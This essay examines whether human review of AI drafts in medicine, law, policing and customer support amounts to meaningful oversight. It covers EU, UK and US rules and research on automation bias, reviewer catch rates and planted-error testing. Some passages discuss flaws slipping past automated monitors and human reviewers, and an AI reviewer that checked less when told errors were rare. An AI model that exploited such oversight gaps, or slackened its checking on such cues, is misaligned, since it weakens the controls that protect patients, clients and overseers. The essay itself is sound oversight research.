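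The same approach could help with AI drafts, where serious errors are rare enough for reviewers to stop expecting them. Suppose a clinician reviews 4,400 drafts a year, and one in 200 contains a serious error. If the hospital plants an error in one draft in 100, she will encounter errors three times as often. If she catches 31 of the 44 errors planted over the year, her catch rate is about 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who misses most errors, but not to rank colleagues who perform similarly.

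At a minute each, the planted errors would take the clinician less than an hour a year. Most of the work would fall on whoever writes them and makes sure they do no harm. A planted dose could reach a patient, a danger that doesn't arise in baggage screening, where a false image can't put a weapon on a plane. When the clinician presses "send", the software would have to stop the message, show her the error and restore the original text. A law firm would need a similar safeguard before a memo was sent, and a software company before a change reached its product. An organisation with a legal duty to keep drafts would also have to label the altered ones.

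If staff invent crude errors to test reviewers, reviewers will learn to look for crude errors. A hospital could instead reuse errors that clinicians caught in earlier drafts. To recreate an omission, it could delete a sentence that a clinician had to add. It would also have to count how often reviewers change text that was already right, since constant testing could make them distrust good drafts.

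Airport screeners are professionals, but looking for a gun in a suitcase is a narrower task than judging a letter or a legal argument. None of the experiments with AI drafts tested whether planting errors improves everyday review. A hospital could test this by planting errors in the drafts at a random half of its clinics and having independent clinicians check a sample of the replies sent from every clinic for errors that nobody had planted.

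## What do laws and professional rules ask of the person who signs?

Most laws and professional rules on AI drafts either require a person to review the draft or excuse an organisation from some other duty if a person reviews it. They give much less detail about how to review it. None covered here requires reviewers to record their own view before opening the draft or to catch a minimum share of errors.

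### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets its most demanding rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular case. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on the output.

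General warnings did little in the experiments on anchoring and on opinionated writing assistants, yet a provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a banner over every draft saying that AI can make mistakes. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital, for example, decides how many drafts a doctor has to clear in a morning, and the provider may never know the number. Laux and Ruschemeier also consider the awareness requirement hard to enforce.

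Under Article 26, the hospital, like any organisation that uses a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 gives the reviewer the power to override a draft, but doesn't require her to work out whether she should. Neither article sets a minimum time per case.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Suppliers that replace the language model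 behind a drafting tool every few months will need to know whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The detailed technical standards are also late. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers providers' quality management.

The Act already requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", whatever kind of drafting tool they use. These measures could include teaching staff about automation bias. The July 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and the Act now states that employers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

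### Which drafting tools are high-risk?

A tool can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because its intended use is listed in Annex III or because it is part of a regulated product. In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of Annex III for consultation, in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), an article by the software vendor Secure Privacy. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

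The list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The draft guidelines treat judges' tools as follows:

| What the tool does for a judge | Classification in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Finds precedents from the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Checks the judge's finished draft for factual points it doesn't address | Exempt, if it doesn't suggest the answers |
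| Corrects the style of a judgment the judge has drafted | Exempt |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not on the list |

A provider can't take a tool off the high-risk list by requiring a person to review its output. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what the tool is for. The exemption for "preparatory" tasks, such as indexing a file, doesn't cover a specific recommendation about a case. The Commission thinks such a recommendation plays a decisive role even if a person then makes the decision. This view fits the evidence on anchoring reasonably well.

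The exemptions in the table also give suppliers a reason to build tools that let the judge reach a decision first. Software that drafts the ruling has to meet all the high-risk requirements, while software that criticises a ruling the judge has already drafted may avoid them. The guidelines don't describe this difference as a remedy for anchoring.

The draft guidelines exclude lawyers' own tools from the high-risk list because lawyers don't act on behalf of the court. If a lawyer and a judge used the same program to analyse the same dispute, only the version sold for judges would be high-risk. A judge who adopts a passage from the lawyer's brief may still be relying on the program's reasoning.

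Most other drafts that doctors and office workers use daily also seem to fall outside the list. It covers the triage of emergency patients, but not ordinary visit notes or replies to patients. A medical drafting tool could still be high-risk under the product rules if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. This is more likely if the tool suggests diagnoses than if it only writes up the conversation. Code suggestions and replies for support agents are not listed uses in themselves.

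### When a signed decision is still automated

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies now, whether or not a tool is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, normally including the right to have a human intervene.

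Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve each result as a "token gesture". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline of its method and argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost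 every time. The judges were concerned that people would otherwise get no explanation of their scores, because the bank couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to draft refusal letters, and an officer signs nearly all of them unchanged. By analogy with SCHUFA, the draft may be the real decision, even though the officer signs the letter. But the ruling concerned a numerical score, and the court didn't define how much reliance counts as "strongly".

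The test is also separate from whether reliance is warranted. In the earlier example of a lawyer valuing a claim, the best weight on a strong draft was 0.9, which would presumably count as drawing strongly on it. The officer could therefore be right to follow good drafts closely and still bring the decision under Article 22. The applicant would then get the article's protections, but the officer wouldn't need to follow the drafts any less.

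The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs, whether they must see the underlying evidence, or how often they should disagree. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

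British organisations can now make most significant decisions by machine, provided they tell people, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, still face stricter limits. Neither the safeguards nor the limits apply if a person was meaningfully involved, so an organisation has an incentive to classify a quick approval as meaningful involvement.

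### Review that removes a notice

AB 3030, a California law in force since January 2025, applies to clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and an explanation of how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

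California's law doesn't define "reviewed" or require the provider to open the patient's record, change the draft or note what she checked. A doctor who read a faulty draft and missed the error, as doctors often did in the experiment with planted errors, could send it without telling the patient that AI had written it.

The EU has a similar rule for published text. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen's summary, *European Commission publishes final guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. A hospital's public web page about a measles outbreak could need a notice, but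 a reply to one patient would not need one under this rule because it isn't published.

The EU exemption is harder to satisfy than California's. The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* in July 2026. According to *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines require substantive review rather than a cursory check. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a material change after the editor has signed off, so an editor who approves an article and then has a chatbot shorten it would have to review it again.

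Both exemptions give organisations a reason to review as little as they can. A Californian clinic that sends 20,000 AI-drafted replies a year would need 333 hours to check them properly, at a minute each, but only 28 hours to click "approve" on them, at five seconds each. Approving a message without reading it breaks the law, but the clinic's log may show the same approval either way. The clinic also has a reason to drop the notice, since patients in one survey were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved.

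The exemptions still have a sensible purpose. If every message needed a notice, a reply that a doctor had checked line by line would carry the same notice as one that nobody had opened. Without the exemptions, clinics would have less reason to pay clinicians to read the drafts. But a clinic gets the full benefit for any review that qualifies, however brief. Lawmakers could keep the incentive and make it harder to abuse by requiring clinics to audit a random sample of reviewed messages.

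### Lawyers and doctors remain responsible

Professional rules regulate the person rather than the tool. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state enforces its own rules. It applies existing duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty to courts, and adds that lawyers may not rely on AI alone for work that calls for professional judgment.

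How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion allows less checking when a lawyer has already tested a tool on the same kind of work. For example, a lawyer with hundreds of contracts to summarise could check the AI's summaries of a smaller set against her own reading before relying on the rest. This is close to warranted reliance, because it bases trust on measured accuracy. But the opinion doesn't specify how large the set should be or how many errors are too many. If she reads 30 contracts and finds no errors in the summaries, the true error rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

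The opinion also allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for the time they spend instructing the AI and reviewing the draft for accuracy and completeness, but not for the hours the AI saved. They are therefore paid for careful review. Under a fixed fee, the firm has an incentive to check less, because each hour of checking reduces its profit.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. In 1989 the Supreme Court described this responsibility as personal and said the signer can't delegate it. Courts can therefore punish a lawyer for an invented citation without deciding whether AI or a junior colleague produced it. The rule offers less protection when a draft omits a good claim.

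Australia applies the same principle to doctors. Ahpra, the national regulator of health practitioners, stated in its 2024 guidance on AI that they remain responsible for safe care and must apply their own judgment to anything AI produces. Those who use an AI scribe must check that its notes are accurate and relevant. The guidance also covers patients' consent to the recording, but it doesn't specify how soon after the visit practitioners should check the notes.

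Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, classifies scribes by their intended purpose. A scribe that only turns a conversation into a note is not a medical device, but one that proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician didn't mention is a device and needs approval. The scribe at UC Davis did something similar by mistake when it added an instruction to start aspirin. Because the Australian rule depends on purpose, catching such a mistake in an ordinary scribe is left mainly to the doctor.

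### Can the clinician see the basis?

US law draws a similar boundary for software that advises clinicians. Such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Fourth, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the maker doesn't intend her to rely primarily on it.

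The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency recommends that suppliers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language and show which patient information a recommendation is based on. Software for time-critical decisions generally can't qualify, because a clinician in an emergency has no time to review that basis.

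Before the revision, the FDA treated software that gives a single specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. A draft reply usually contains just one course of action, so this change could help suppliers of drafting tools, but the clinician may see no alternative to compare with the draft.

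Like Article 14 in Europe, the condition concerns what the software makes possible. A tool can qualify by linking each recommendation to a guideline and the relevant test results, even if most doctors never open the links. A language model can cite a guideline that supports its advice, but the citation doesn't prove that the guideline led to the advice. The doctor can still check whether the advice is justified, which is probably what matters most for the patient.

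### Keeping the first draft

California requires police forces to keep the first AI draft of a report, which anyone would need to find out later what the reviewer changed. The law, SB 524, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to police reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI, typically from body camera audio. The force must keep the draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings went into the draft.

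SB 524 requires an officer's report to state that AI helped write it and to name the program. The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Unlike AB 3030, which lets a clinic drop the notice after review, SB 524 requires it either way, so an officer can't avoid disclosing the use of AI by signing quickly.

The law responded to a gap in record-keeping. When legislators were considering it, Draft One, a widely used report-writing tool from the police equipment company Axon, did not keep its original drafts. A defence lawyer who found a false sentence in a report couldn't tell whether the officer or the AI had written it. An officer could also blame the AI for the error in court, and nobody could check whether that was true.

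By comparing the AI draft with the signed report, the lawyer can see what the officer changed, and she can use the recording to look for what the draft left out. But she can't see what the officer would have written from memory. If the draft describes a suspect as "aggressive" and the officer leaves the word in, she can't tell from the record whether he remembers the suspect that way or just found the word acceptable. Under the law, the AI draft is not the officer's statement, so only the signed report counts as his account.

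Few other professions have such a rule. AB 3030 doesn't require clinics to keep the drafts that clinicians edit. The EU AI Act will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but it doesn't specifically require them to keep the text of each draft.

### Judges who sign a party's findings

Long before AI, courts had to decide whether a signed draft was the signer's own judgment. After a trial without a jury, American judges have to set out the facts they found, and busy judges often ask the winning side's lawyers to write a draft. Some have signed that draft unchanged.

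The leading case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1985. Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme, and the city hired a younger man. The trial judge told both sides in a short memo that she had won her discrimination case, then asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge's final version differed from it considerably. An appeals court nevertheless examined the findings with special suspicion because her lawyer had drafted them, and reversed the decision.

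The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's ruling. It criticised judges who copy findings verbatim, and noted that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it held that even when a judge copies every word, "the findings are those of the court". An appeals court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong, the same standard that applies to findings the judge wrote herself.

This rule settles who is responsible for the text, but not whose thinking it contains. It is practical because an appeals court would struggle to investigate how a judge made up her mind. It also protects findings that a judge adopted because they were right. But it gives the same protection to findings that a judge copied without thinking, unless they are clearly wrong.

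Other courts have looked for signs of independent thought. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeals court sent a case back after a judge adopted nearly all of one side's proposed opinion, including its legal reasoning. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), Canada's Supreme Court considered a judgment in which 321 of 368 paragraphs came almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions. It held that copying alone didn't show that the judge had failed to consider the case. The judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them.

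Under the Canadian approach, a judge who copied 87% of an AI draft's paragraphs could still have exercised her own judgment, if her reasons show that she dealt with the important issues. This test is more informative than an edit rate because it depends on which parts she accepted and why.

The comparison with AI is limited, though, because the judge in *Anderson* had announced who won before he asked for the draft, so the lawyer's text couldn't have determined that result. The city also knew who had written the draft and had a chance to challenge it. If a judge reads an AI draft before making up her mind, the draft could influence who wins, and the losing side may never learn that it existed or get a chance to challenge it.

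## When does reviewing a draft amount to meaningful oversight?

A signature shows who is responsible for a text, and a law can require someone to review it, but neither ensures that the review is effective. Researchers have tried to identify the conditions a reviewer must meet for the review to protect anyone. Critics doubt that most reviewers can meet them, and in many tasks the AI alone now does better than the person who checks it.

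### Four conditions, three reviewers

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning she can change the outcome. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She needs self-control, which includes being alert enough to choose an action and carry it out. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

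A doctor checking a draft note from a patient visit she conducted does well on most of these. She can change any line or refuse to sign, and she remembers the visit, so she has evidence that didn't come from the draft. Her memory is less reliable for details such as a dose, and by the evening she may be too tired to concentrate, which weakens her self-control. Her intentions are mostly fitting, though she also wants to finish work for the day.

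A lawyer who hasn't read the cases cited in a memo has complete power over it, but she lacks epistemic access, because she can tell whether the argument is coherent but not whether the cases support it. She could read the cases in an afternoon, but a fixed fee gives her a reason not to, since she wouldn't be paid for the extra time.

A support agent with ten seconds per reply can edit an AI's suggestion but may not have time to read it, since 60 words take 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, from real options that are merely unattractive. Rewriting replies is an unattractive option if it would make the agent miss her hourly target. If she can reword a refusal but can't grant the refund the customer deserves, her power over the refund is a pseudo-option. A quick glance may still be enough for a password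 reset, because the oversight needed depends on the context.

Sterz and colleagues think a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so they define effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Taken literally, this would excuse the lawyer for missing the invented case, because she didn't know it was invented and so lacked epistemic access. Most people would still blame her, because she could have checked. The conditions are therefore more useful for predicting whether a review will work than for assigning blame when it fails.

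Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by its results, meaning how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding standards for the person overseeing the AI: taking over when it fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it well enough that the two together do better than either alone. An employer can check the four conditions before anyone uses a tool, but needs results to find out whether meeting them was enough.

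### The case against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and other official documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

Green argues that people can't oversee software in the way that policies require. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant, which raised detention rates. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. Organisations adopt software because it outperforms their staff in some way, then ask the same staff to check it, which can be harder than making the decision themselves.

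Green argues that the promise of human review also makes flawed tools easier to adopt and lets the people who chose them avoid blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to show that their staff can oversee a tool before they adopt it, and then to seek public approval.

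Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and facial matches, which give a reviewer little to examine besides a number or a photograph. A drafted letter gives a reviewer more to check, but it can also be wrong in more ways. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room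 had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

A clinic could put a doctor in a similar position by giving her 60 drafts to review in half an hour. If she approves one that leaves out an urgent warning, an investigator will see that she approved it and may never ask how much time she had. She still has more control than the operators had, because she can read the whole draft and refuse to send it.

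People seem to notice when they have little real control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. A reviewer who feels this way about AI drafts may decide that reading them carefully is pointless.

### Rejected advice and accountability

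Reviewers don't approve everything an AI drafts, and clinicians left most AI-drafted replies unused. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians often adopted only some of an AI's recommendations, and very few of their changes made their plans worse. When the AI advised starting a thyroid drug before a confirming test, one physician rejected the advice.

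In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked the everyday work of 389 radiologists at a US health system whose software flagged possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of these flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun to defer to them. Some radiologists rejected half the flags and others almost none, so it is unlikely that all of them relied on the software to the right degree.

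Accountability also has value of its own. A patient who gets bad advice can ask a named doctor to explain and correct it, and a court can punish a careless lawyer. Reviewers may also be more attentive if they know they might have to explain themselves. But Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can have the opposite effect. A reviewer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the software may stop overriding it.

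Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, several people can be responsible for the same failure, so holding the reviewer responsible doesn't have to excuse her employer, as Green fears it will. A hospital manager who sets an impossible pace can share the blame with the doctor who signed the draft.

### How many errors get through?

Review can help even if it is far from perfect. How much it helps depends on a simple sum:

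errors that reach users = (drafts × error rate × share missed) + errors that reviewers introduce

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers introduce five more errors by changing correct text.

| | Reviewer misses 20% | Reviewer misses 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 50 | 50 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 35 |
| Errors introduced | 5 | 5 |
| Errors that reach users | 15 | 40 |

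Without review, all 50 errors would reach users, so even the reviewer who misses 70% of them does some good. Physicians missed roughly that share in the experiment with faulty replies to patients.

Whether the AI has made the work safer is a separate question that depends on how often professionals make serious errors unaided. If they make them in 3% of texts, that is 30 errors in 1,000 texts. Using AI drafts would cut that number to 15 with the careful reviewer and raise it to 40 with the careless one. A reviewer who missed half of the errors in the drafts would break even, with 25 missed errors and five new ones. If the unaided error rate is 6%, AI drafts are safer even with the careless reviewer.

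Green and the defenders of imperfect review can therefore both be right. Poor review is better than none, but an organisation that adopts a tool because someone will check its output can still make more errors than it did without the tool.

As AI drafts improve, reviewers have fewer errors to fix, so the errors they introduce matter more. If only five in 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer who misses 70% of them lets through 3.5 on average. If she still introduces five of her own, 8.5 reach users, compared with five without review. A reviewer who changes very little would probably introduce fewer, but she improves the drafts only if she fixes more errors than she adds.

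### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

In several recent experiments, the AI alone scored higher than the clinicians who used it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, on difficult written cases. Some worked without AI, and the others answered first and then saw a suggestion from GPT-5. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed diseases of the voice box before and after seeing an AI's provisional answer. The table also includes the trial by Everett and colleagues, which compared working in two different orders. In that trial, the gap between the AI alone and physicians with AI could be due to chance.

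| | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Voice box diseases | 49.8% | 56.8% | 71.4% |
| General medical cases | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

The doctors with kidney cases often rejected good advice. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected it in only 85 of 178 cases. *RareLens* (2026) found a similar gap in rare diseases and suggests that doctors may distrust software that contradicts them or be anchored on their first diagnosis.

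The doctors seemed much better at resisting bad advice, since only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appear to include any answers GPT-5 agreed with, which would make this a weaker test of resistance. These doctors also scored only 25.4% before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, while doctors who had no AI scored 37.2%. The gap may be chance, or the doctors may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming.

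The pattern is older than today's models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that did not generate text or images. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve on that better performer when people outperformed the AI, and to do worse when the AI outperformed people.

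In an update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 0.18 to 0.52).

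That second figure is probably somewhat too large. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the comparison always uses the higher score. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it largely misses the newest models. The AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks, while the two performed similarly on creative tasks. Producing a draft is creative work and reviewing one is a series of decisions, so it's hard to know how well the average applies to reviewing drafts.

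In theory, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it if she knows when to overrule it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes an ideal pair, in which the person knows how reliable both she and the machine are and weighs their evidence accordingly. The pair never does worse than its better member. The model uses a number called d′ for how well each can tell, for example, sick patients from healthy ones. The pair's d′ can be at most

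√(person's d′² + AI's d′²)

If the person's d′ is 1 and the AI's is 2, the limit for the two combined is √5, or about 2.24. When half the patients are sick, the person would be right about 69% of the time, the AI about 84%, and a perfect combination about 87%. Combining them would therefore add at most three points to the AI's score, and a reviewer who trusts herself slightly too much could easily cancel that gain.

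Choosing which answers to overrule also gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose the AI gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right. Each time a reviewer reverses one, she either fixes a mistake or makes one, so she improves accuracy only if more than half of her reversals correct mistakes. If she picked decisions at random, only 10% of her reversals would, so she has to do more than five times better than chance. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she has to do more than 50 times better than chance.

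These experiments leave out some of what a reviewer can contribute. A written case gives the doctor and the AI the same facts, but a doctor at work may also know that the patient never takes her tablets or looks worse than she did last week. The doctor can also take over when the software fails, and can ask how much treatment a frail patient wants, a question that has no correct answer for an AI to find. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer may do more good by looking for facts the AI didn't have than by deciding the whole case again.

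Some people already argue for removing the reviewer. epocrates reports a prediction that AI alone may soon provide better care at five cognitive medical tasks than physicians working alone or with AI that they control. Two of the four people who made the prediction hold commercial positions in autonomous care. Even if the prediction is right, regulation and liability are still based on the assumption that a human is supervising, so a clinic might keep a reviewer who adds little beyond being the person held responsible for errors.

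### Why edit rates mislead

Judging reviewers by how many drafts they change can favor the one who misses more errors. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a serious error. The first changes 40 drafts, each time to correct a serious error, and so misses 20% of the errors. The second changes 400, mostly to adjust the wording, but corrects only 15 serious errors and misses 70%.

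The radiologists' disagreements with their software are just as hard to interpret. Those who moved the cursor over only 8% of the AI's alerts, a sign that they paid the alerts little attention, agreed with 81% of its flags. So did those who moved it over 45% of the alerts, while radiologists in between agreed with 91%. Two radiologists can therefore reject the same share of flags even though one ignores the software and the other examines it closely.

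Careful checking may not involve much visible activity. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a fault that the project's automatic checks didn't reveal, and participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. When they fixed it, they had spent more of their time not typing (62.2%, compared with 42.5% when they missed it), presumably reading or thinking. They had not typed faster or deleted more.

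Even when reviewers edit a draft's content, they may not improve it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, physicians reported that on average 40% of sections needed changes likely to matter clinically, but their edits did not significantly improve the diagnoses or plans.

A target for edits would make oversight less meaningful. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the person agrees with the algorithm too often. A reviewer who receives excellent drafts could satisfy such a rule only by changing text that was already right.

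### Testing the review

Most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Employers will therefore have to test their own staff to find out how well they review drafts.

The most direct test of oversight is how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch. Their stated confidence is a poor substitute. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed a hidden fault, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

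The seeded errors should include omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that physicians reviewing faulty replies to patients caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, although omissions seem harder to notice.

Employers should also repeat the test, because seeing an agent fail may keep reviewers alert only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came right after one in which the agent had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11, though these numbers are small.

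A high catch rate can still be misleading if reviewers see only some of the drafts. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If software sends a reviewer drafts that contain 60% of the errors and she catches 80% of those, she stops 48% of all the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes counting the seeded flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. It reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag.

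Reviewers' edits can be sampled to see how many change facts, advice or reasoning rather than wording, and whether those changes were right. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also suggests recording whether each defect is found during review, afterwards, or once the product is in use. If reviewers find 30 defects and users later find another 20, review caught at most 60% of them, since some defects may never be found.

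Time per item can show that a review never happened, since nobody can read a 400-word note in five seconds. A long time is weaker evidence that a review did happen, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, but some of the extra time probably went into fixing the fault.

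*Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in drafts and varied how much an AI reviewer checked them. The reviewer caught none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it was told that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. People may respond differently, but a manager who keeps telling staff how good the drafts are should expect them to check less.

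A second professional who works without seeing the draft can reveal what it left out. She records her own answers for a random sample of cases, and someone compares them with the versions the reviewer signed. She needs enough time and the original evidence, because experts miss errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The sample must also be large enough to give a useful estimate. If an audit finds serious faults in eight of 200 signed notes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

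A reviewer must also be able to refuse a draft without being penalised. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers can't exercise independent judgment in practice, and recommends checking whether their organisation protects them when they do. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in the use of language models, notes that the authority to override depends on whether the institution is willing to accept the consequences.

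An employer can measure how much harder it is for reviewers to reject a draft than to accept it by comparing how long each takes and looking at what happened to the people who rejected the most. If a support agent spends an afternoon rewriting bad suggestions and loses her bonus for it, she will probably send the next day's suggestions unedited.
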